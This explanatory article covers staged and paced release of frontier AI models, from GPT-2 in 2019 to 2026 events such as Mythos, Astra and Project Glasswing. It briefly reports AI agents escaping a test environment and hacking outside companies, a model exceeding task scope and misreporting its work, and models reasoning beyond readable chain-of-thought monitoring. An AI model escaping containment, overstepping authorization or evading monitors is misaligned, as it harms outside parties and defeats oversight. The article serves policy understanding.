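# Staged and paced release of frontier AI models, and whether a rival's restraint can justify a release

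## What do "staged release" and "pacing" mean?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. During 2026, several of these companies held back finished models, gave new ones first to a small number of vetted users, or slowed work on later models. All three practices are now commonly called "pacing", although a developer can follow one without the others.

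People in the industry do not agree on what "paced" means, and the disagreement matters in a case like this one. Developer A finishes a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, judges it too dangerous for the public, and keeps it back. Developer B has a model of about the same ability. B puts its model on sale, explains that it did so because A was holding back, and calls its own conduct paced. Whether B has used the word correctly depends on which definition is applied.

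Events in the first half of 2026 came fairly close to this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work, according to pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?*. Meanwhile, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-5.5. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks (standard tests of hacking skill), and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Equal scores do not prove that two models are equally dangerous in use, so whether these two are "comparable" is open to argument. B's claim to be pacing belongs only to the imagined case.

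### From pretraining to general release

A developer first pretrains a model on a large body of data, which gives the model its basic capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earned a good score. During training, the developer tests how capable and how dangerous the model is.

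Internal deployment begins when the model works well enough for employees to use it. They may use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. As AI systems take over more of this work, the developer gets closer to recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

Outsiders usually get access later. Under trusted access, vetted users such as security defenders get a model or capability that the public does not. General release makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer.

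A developer can wait at any of these points:

- **Before pretraining.** Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November 2026 to January.
- **During later training.** In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, reported.
- **Before or during internal deployment.** Anthropic has begun to keep each new frontier model out of research on more capable successors for its first 14 days, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).
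- **Before general release.** This is withholding: the developer keeps a finished model from the public, whether or not it uses the model internally. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, by the account of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported.

Delaying pretraining postpones the next increase in capability, whereas delaying release after training postpones only the public's access to a more capable model that already exists and that the developer may keep using in the meantime.

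Early delays are also harder to see from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical column Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed run or will see the day pretraining starts. Customers can notice that a product hasn't been released if the developer has told them it exists.

### Three practices under one word

OpenAI did all three of the things that people call pacing within about two months of 2026, which makes it a convenient example.

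Staged release means opening access in steps, for instance from internal testers to vetted partners to the public, with checks between the steps. OpenAI began a phased rollout of its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It also kept the model's strongest hacking-related features from most users. A stage can thus apply to a single capability while the rest of the model goes on general sale. Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Neon in November. Paying subscribers could select the model in Google's app, while a cybersecurity version was to go to "trusted defenders" through a separate programme, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026).

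Misuse classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests to a model and block or reroute them, help make such a split possible. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra's cyber capabilities would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

Delaying general release is different because the public gets nothing from the model until the delay ends, and may never get it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within the scope and authorization of its tasks, or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI never released that version to the public and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping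 Prior Release* (2026) reports.

The remaining practice is slowing the development of the next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, uses "pacing" in this sense. It discusses safeguards "across all stages of the training process", and so covers the risks of building and testing a model as well as those of selling it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in July that the company might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

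In practice, writers mix these senses, sometimes within one news item. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model. "Critical" is a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Axios' headline, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), was about release, but the article reported that OpenAI would slow *development* of Astra until the right safeguards were in place and would do more testing before any release. Two weeks later, the technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, treated held-back models and paused development as parts of one "caution flag" moment. He added that no formal agreement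 to slow down existed.

The distinction matters because release and development can change pace in opposite directions, with one slowing while the other speeds up. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in August that releases were slowing while developers kept using their newest models to improve the next ones, which was widening the gap between public and internal models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried his remarks in *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. This is one analyst's reading, and outsiders have few ways to measure the gap.

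Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, but it scored only one point above Gemini 4 Carbon on the index published in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). How often a developer releases models is therefore weak evidence of how fast their capability is growing.

### The open letter of July 2026

The word "pacing" spread largely through a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of frontier developers published on July 28, 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. More than 1,200 people signed the statement, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI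 and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

The signatories argued that leading developers believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need to buy time. But each company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

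The signatories asked for the option of a slowdown but did not call for one at that moment. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, signed while saying that he did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown might be necessary, only that a plan for one had to exist. The signatories wanted the power to slow automated development, and their request did not address how long a company should hold back a finished product.

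The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people with quite different views of the danger could sign the letter because its drafters separated preparing to intervene from intervening, and used "pacing" where earlier campaigners had spoken of a pause or a shutdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the drafters had compromised too much to get that breadth. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean models breaking out of test environments or machines replacing humanity, and that "may need" understated the case. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to leave it that way.

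Support was also uneven across companies. Mowshowitz reproduced a rough count that compared names on the letter's website with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. He noticed that names from SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, were conspicuously absent.

### Amodei's definition and a narrower one

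*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives the most explicit definition of pacing by the head of a developer. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and third-party evaluators confirm this. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed that embedded evaluators do the confirming. These are outside assessors who have employee-like access to a developer and check whether it keeps its safety promises.

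Amodei tied the definition to what developers do with the time. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about misbehaving AI, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones. He has since rejected "stopping or pausing" outright as infeasible and undesirable, though he still wants the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

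But Amodei also wrote in the September essay, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." That is about speed, while the definition is about taking adequate time, with no number given for "adequate." If safety work went quickly, a developer could take all the time its evaluators thought adequate and still improve its models as fast as before.

An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, discusses how Chinese developers would respond to an American slowdown. It counts limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as pacing. It does not count longer holds before public release, since a hold "doesn't slow how fast capabilities grow". The article adds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, so a hold need not interrupt their own work.

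A company can be pacing under one definition but not the other. Suppose a developer withholds a model for six months, spends that time on safeguards that outside evaluators then approve, and meanwhile uses the model to build a better one. It could fairly claim to be pacing under Amodei's definition, but not under ChinaTalk's. A developer that halved its computing power but sold every model the day it finished training, with hardly any testing, would be pacing under ChinaTalk's definition but not Amodei's.

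A hold could also slow rival developers while the company holding its model continues its own work as before. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain perhaps six months of progress by learning from American models and methods, and that if American companies held their models for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months' worth of new material to learn from.

### Marginal risk and voluntary commitments

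Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk already posed by models that others have released. A model that is good at breaking into computers adds little risk if attackers can already rent an equally good one, and a great deal if they cannot. An estimate of marginal risk therefore changes when a competitor releases or withdraws a model, even if the developer's own model stays the same.

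A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces and that the developer who made it can rewrite. Most of the restraint described so far rests on such promises or on no promise at all. According to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give sufficient assurance about risk. Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes with approval.

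Some safety policies also contain what may be called a rival clause, which lets a developer change its own requirements in response to what its competitors do. A developer with such a clause can lower its safeguards after a rival's release without violating its policy.

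## How did developers come to hold models back?

In early 2019, AI researchers normally published their trained models along with their papers. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared people would misuse the other three, mostly to produce fake news. Other groups soon had to decide whether to respect a restriction they had never agreed to. The models of that period were very weak by today's standards, but the groups' arguments have come up again in 2026.

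### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. One of OpenAI's examples began with a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model went on to write plausible news copy about them, complete with a named biologist from the University of La Paz. The four versions differed in their number of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training and that researchers collectively call its weights. Larger versions generally wrote more coherently. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, give these steps:

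| 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The scientific paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, so that others could build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report, and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detection model |

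OpenAI said it was worried about fake news, impersonation by email, and automated abuse on social media. It wanted to watch how people used each version before publishing a larger one, and to give researchers and the public time to adapt.

OpenAI staff gave further reasons in interviews with Toby Shevlane for his thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the decision was partly symbolic. He argued that progress was fast, and that if researchers did not start to change their publishing habits while it still looked like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. He also mentioned Google, where a team had described a related system in January 2019 and listed generating "realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and his colleagues assumed that Google would publish in the ordinary way, and they wanted to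 frame the discussion first. Competition therefore affected even this first case of restraint. OpenAI had to move before anyone else, because withholding a capability that others already offer achieves very little.

Academics who worked on language were largely critical. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many of them thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. The digital rights group EFF worried that other private laboratories would treat OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less, and that research would come to resemble an arms race between large companies. The decision also had defenders, including The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the common belief that access to AI is good in itself.

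I think the suspicion of hype was almost unavoidable.

Shevlane explains that calling a model newly dangerous also implies that it is new, so other researchers hear a claim for scientific credit. Progress in the field was also gradual, which made it hard to identify the first dangerous model. One researcher mocked the idea that an improvement of 0.8 on a standard language test had suddenly made GPT-2 dangerous.

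### What OpenAI did with the nine months

OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the unreleased versions, an early form of the trusted access to Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners in 2026. Under the standard agreement, a partner could not share the model or use it commercially. It had to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

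Some of the partners' results favored releasing the largest version of GPT-2, and others favored holding it back. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that it was more inclined to publish the largest version because the last gain was small. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

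The detection results were less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but the company had written in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found some people discussing misuse but no one writing code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion. They concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They could say much less about governments and sophisticated criminals, who don't plan their operations on public forums.

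The report's lessons were mostly about other laboratories. Before February, OpenAI did not know whether or how quickly others would build a similar model, and it later struggled to find out how far the various copies had progressed. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "the impact of an individual publication decision often depends on others' publication decisions", and asked laboratories to try ways of talking to each other before publishing. They also wanted better methods for weighing harms against benefits in advance, which they had found difficult, and a simpler way to share models with outside researchers, because each agreement had taken long negotiation. Every additional partner also made a leak more likely.

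### Leahy holds back his copy

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The best-known case was that of Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, who announced in June that he had copied the largest version and would publish it unless someone changed his mind.

Leahy told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed, and that the secrecy made the project more attractive to him. The work took him about 200 hours. Google gave him the computing power, which he valued at around $43,000.

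Leahy then spoke to Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than the company had done in public, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. This shifted Leahy's view of the harms, but he still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then told him instead that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage. The researcher said the important question was whether AI researchers could establish, before much more powerful systems arrived, that a laboratory may take its time when it is unsure about safety.

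Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm. He thought the existing custom was to publish everything or be laughed at, and he felt he had been part of the problem.

His copy was poor. *Addendum* reports its scores on three language tests where lower is better, including one on which it scored 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. He still withheld it, writing that someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and that publishing it would undermine his message. However, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* shows that he had put his training code online, along with instructions for building the dataset.

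### Gokaslan and Cohen publish theirs

In August 2019, two days after OpenAI's third step in releasing GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of the model. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, gives two main reasons for the release.

Two master's students with no experience in language modelling copied the model OpenAI was holding back, using about $50,000 worth of computing power. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy. Since many other people could copy it too, they said, a delay might leave attackers with the model while most researchers went without.

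Their other reason was that publishing a large language model would help people build detectors, since such models were then the most effective tools for recognising text that similar models had written. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, Cohen also said that publication allowed everyone to have an important conversation about security.

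Leahy and the Brown students, Gokaslan and Cohen, agreed that GPT-2 was fairly easy to copy. They disagreed about releasing a copy because they were considering different consequences. Gokaslan and Cohen looked at how much one more copy would help attackers and defenders in 2019. Leahy was concerned about what other researchers would learn from his example about handling later, more dangerous models, and that concern did not depend on how harmful GPT-2 was.

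Each position has a weakness. If nearly anyone could make a copy, defenders could too, so publishing does less good as well as less harm. It also isn't clear how easy copying was. Shevlane reports that the Brown project used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but that Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. Leahy's argument depends on other people following the norm, and his decision did nothing to keep such models off the internet once others had published theirs.

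### How the restraint ended

Several organisations followed OpenAI, at least for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, withheld a large model of its own. NVIDIA trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters and published only the code, which Cameron attributed to a wish to avoid bad publicity.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. They withheld the largest version from the public in May, although the lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought OpenAI's secrecy was the greater danger because it kept researchers from preparing defences. He sent the weights to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google.

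In September the Grover team published everything. The team said little harm could come of it because other large models were now available. This is an early example of a developer using marginal risk to justify a release. In the same month, Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Its researchers argued that publication made their results reproducible and gave defenders the tools they needed. They also argued that voluntary moratoriums could not control misuse.

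When OpenAI published the largest version of its model in November, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August. It said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a complete test case. But Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Shevlane calls the result a partial success. He estimates that OpenAI made malicious actors wait about four to seven months longer to download a comparable model. He thinks a longer delay would have been hard to organise, since hundreds of organisations did AI research, most of the techniques were already public, and academics build their careers on publishing. Cloud computing companies also had a commercial interest in copies. Google's team gave free computing to several of the groups, and Gokaslan believed that it wanted to show how well large models trained on Google's chips. The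 team asked him and Cohen to publish quietly.

The cost of copying then fell so far that anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). In the retrospective essay that Willison discusses, Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, because a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, which publishes large language models. The group later defended publication by arguing that many well-funded organisations were acquiring such models anyway. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. This argument is much closer to the Brown students' position in 2019 than to Leahy's.

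### From published weights to hosted models

Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, it could not take them back. Developers later moved towards running models on their own computers and letting users send requests, which allows them to monitor use and cut off access. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, arranged the possibilities on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels are:

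1. **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. **Gradual or staged:** the developer opens access over time.
3. **Hosted:** people use the model through the developer's website or app.
4. **Cloud-based or API:** outside programmers can also connect their own software to it.
5. **Downloadable:** people can run the weights on their own machines.
6. **Fully open:** the weights, code and training data are all available.

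A developer can lose control of its position on this scale. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them 12 days later. Solaiman also observed that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so researchers may not learn much in a short gap between stages.

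Another problem was that OpenAI had picked its own partners and decided for itself what their findings meant. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by researchers at Stanford, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors might then be less afraid of losing their access for publishing unflattering findings.

### Claude, ChatGPT and GPT-4

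Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it because the company did not want to speed up the growth of AI capabilities. It explained this decision in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published in March 2023. By then it had begun to deploy Claude, and it said the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. As with Grover, other developers' releases had weakened the case for holding back.

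The most important of those releases was ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* the following February that some OpenAI executives had feared rivals would release chatbots before OpenAI released GPT-4, the stronger model it was preparing, and had also expected to learn from users' feedback. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. These accounts rely largely on unnamed insiders, but they agree that fear of being second hastened the launch.

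OpenAI spent eight months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the system card, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI gave "acceleration risk" as one reason for taking this time. This was the danger that a release would intensify racing between developers, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner.

OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect that risk. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce it, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI did not wait another six months. It also noted that recent launches had shown that quiet publicity has a limited effect when the public can easily use a new capability. ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a modest research preview, fits that description.

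*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the two companies' conduct. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. The paper applies a concept from international relations, the costly signal, which is a statement or action that exposes the sender to political, reputational or financial harm if the sender fails to follow through. Such a signal is more believable than an ordinary promise because a company that did not mean what it said would be reluctant to risk that harm.

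On this reading, Anthropic sent a costly signal of restraint by keeping Claude off the market and giving up revenue it could not later recover. The paper also describes the GPT-4 system card as a costly signal, because OpenAI exposed itself to criticism by publishing its own model's faults. But the paper concludes that the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed the card and spurred other companies to cut corners.

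However, a signal can influence a rival only if the rival receives it in time. Anthropic gave its public explanation more than three months after ChatGPT appeared. If *The Atlantic*'s account is right, OpenAI's leaders had instead heard in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot, which gave them a reason to hurry.

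## How is a frontier model released in stages today?

Most staged releases of 2026 followed roughly the same order: internal use, the developer's own tests, tests by outsiders and sometimes the US government, trusted access, and general release, usually with misuse classifiers. The steps overlap, and a developer can go back a step.

The main fear has also changed since GPT-2, from fake news to hacking.

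### Internal use

The developer alone decides when its employees may start using a new model and what they may do with it.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its strongest models. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

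OpenAI set stricter rules for Astra. On August 7, it concluded that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. From that day, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Much of that work was still on hold eleven days later.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

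Some of this monitoring depends on people being able to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In September, Astra was reported to do part of its reasoning in internal computations that produce no readable text. This alarmed Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, because his team had relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the change was more limited than some reports implied. But he agreed that this kind of monitoring was fragile and becoming less reliable, according to Rediff.

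### The developer's own tests

Developers compare their models with thresholds that they set themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

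On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a browser's protections and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

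Under the framework, OpenAI can release a model rated Critical only if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI, which wrote the standard and ran the tests itself, announced in the same post that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough.

### Testing by outsiders and the US government

Outside organisations also test the models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The institute had no power to block a release. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

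President Trump created a more formal arrangement on June 2 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to design a voluntary scheme with developers. It is meant to work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
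2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance, so a developer could release a model even if the government's testers disliked what they found.

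Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day period, and The Record reported that industry leaders had pressed for 14 days. The final version's 30-day period comes before the partner stage, which usually comes before general release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the public may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days.

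On June 12, ten days after Trump signed his order, the government instead used a compulsory power, issuing an export-control order over national security concerns about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models for all users. The government lifted the restrictions around the beginning of July, after Anthropic added certain safeguards, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. A week later, Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations. Because Fable 5 was already public when the export-control order came, this was closer to a product recall than to a stage in a release.

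OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. It had delayed the public launch because of government requests. The Trump administration approved a broad launch after more testing and meetings with officials, and OpenAI released the model on July 9.

The word "approved" fits poorly because the process was voluntary. Agencies had until about August 1 to design the scheme, and the GPT-5.6 talks took place before then. No law required OpenAI to agree to the government's requests, but the company had just seen officials force a competitor to take its best models offline, which probably made refusing less attractive.

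### Trusted access

Under trusted access, the developer usually picks the users, and the strongest version of the model may never go any further.

On April 7, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). There were about 50 in all. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who had no part in the project, supported the restriction in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

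On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

OpenAI first gave a small group of "alpha testers" full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed with these testers, then open the capabilities to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If the results at this stage were bad, OpenAI would not widen access.

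Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30 it gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). It later said it would open Fairwind, its programme for vetted defenders, to hundreds more participants, who would get a version of Argon with special cyber capabilities (The News International, *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*).

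### What Project Glasswing found

The results of the restricted period are easier to see for Glasswing than for GPT-2 in 2019, because the Glasswing partners used their model to repair things, while the GPT-2 researchers studied the model itself.

According to Anthropic and its partners, by May 22, about six weeks after the launch, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind popular websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

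Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It published figures for each step between finding a flaw and fixing it:

| Open-source flaws, by May 22 | Number | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Checked, out of these | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
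| Found to be real | 1,587 | The same reviewers |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 | Reviewers, maintainers or, for unchecked reports, Claude |
| Patched, out of those reported | 75 | Anthropic's count |

About 91% of the checked flaws were real, but reviewers confirmed the model's high or critical rating for only 62%, so its ratings overstated the severity of some flaws.

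Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said this was partly because it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and that it may have missed patches released without an announcement. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

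Holding a model back protects people only if someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes before attackers get a similar tool. On these figures, the Glasswing partners and Anthropic used the time very well to find flaws, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, needed much more time to fix them. More weeks of restricted access would have helped most if Anthropic had also paid for more people to write patches. It was already supporting a project that helps maintainers handle bug reports, and in June it was discussing with third parties how to expand reviewing and patching.

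### Does trusted access favour large firms?

Most of the first named Glasswing partners were very large companies. One could object that Anthropic gave the best defensive tool to firms that already had excellent security teams, while small software makers and local hospitals had to wait. Early access could also give partners a commercial advantage, because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, as Willison noted, and they can learn how to use it before their competitors.

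The government's role in choosing partners could make this worse. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called Trump's order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about who would count as a trusted partner. Vague criteria would probably help companies that already have good contacts in Washington.

Anthropic answers that large partners maintain software that everyone else depends on. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a small hospital that uses their software can install the fix too. Anthropic used similar reasoning to choose its new partners in June. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added water, power and healthcare organisations, along with some non-profits.

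Anthropic also let partners publish their findings, which its original confidentiality agreements had prevented, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The Trump administration has told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

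This answer works well for shared software but is much weaker for code that a small company wrote for itself, which no Glasswing partner will inspect. The programme was also tiny compared with the need. It had about 200 partners in June, when Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

General release doesn't fully solve the problem either, because misuse classifiers block ordinary customers from using the strongest cyber functions. Anthropic plans to give many more organisations access for specific defensive tasks through its Cyber Verification Program. How well this answers the objection will depend on how easily small firms can join.

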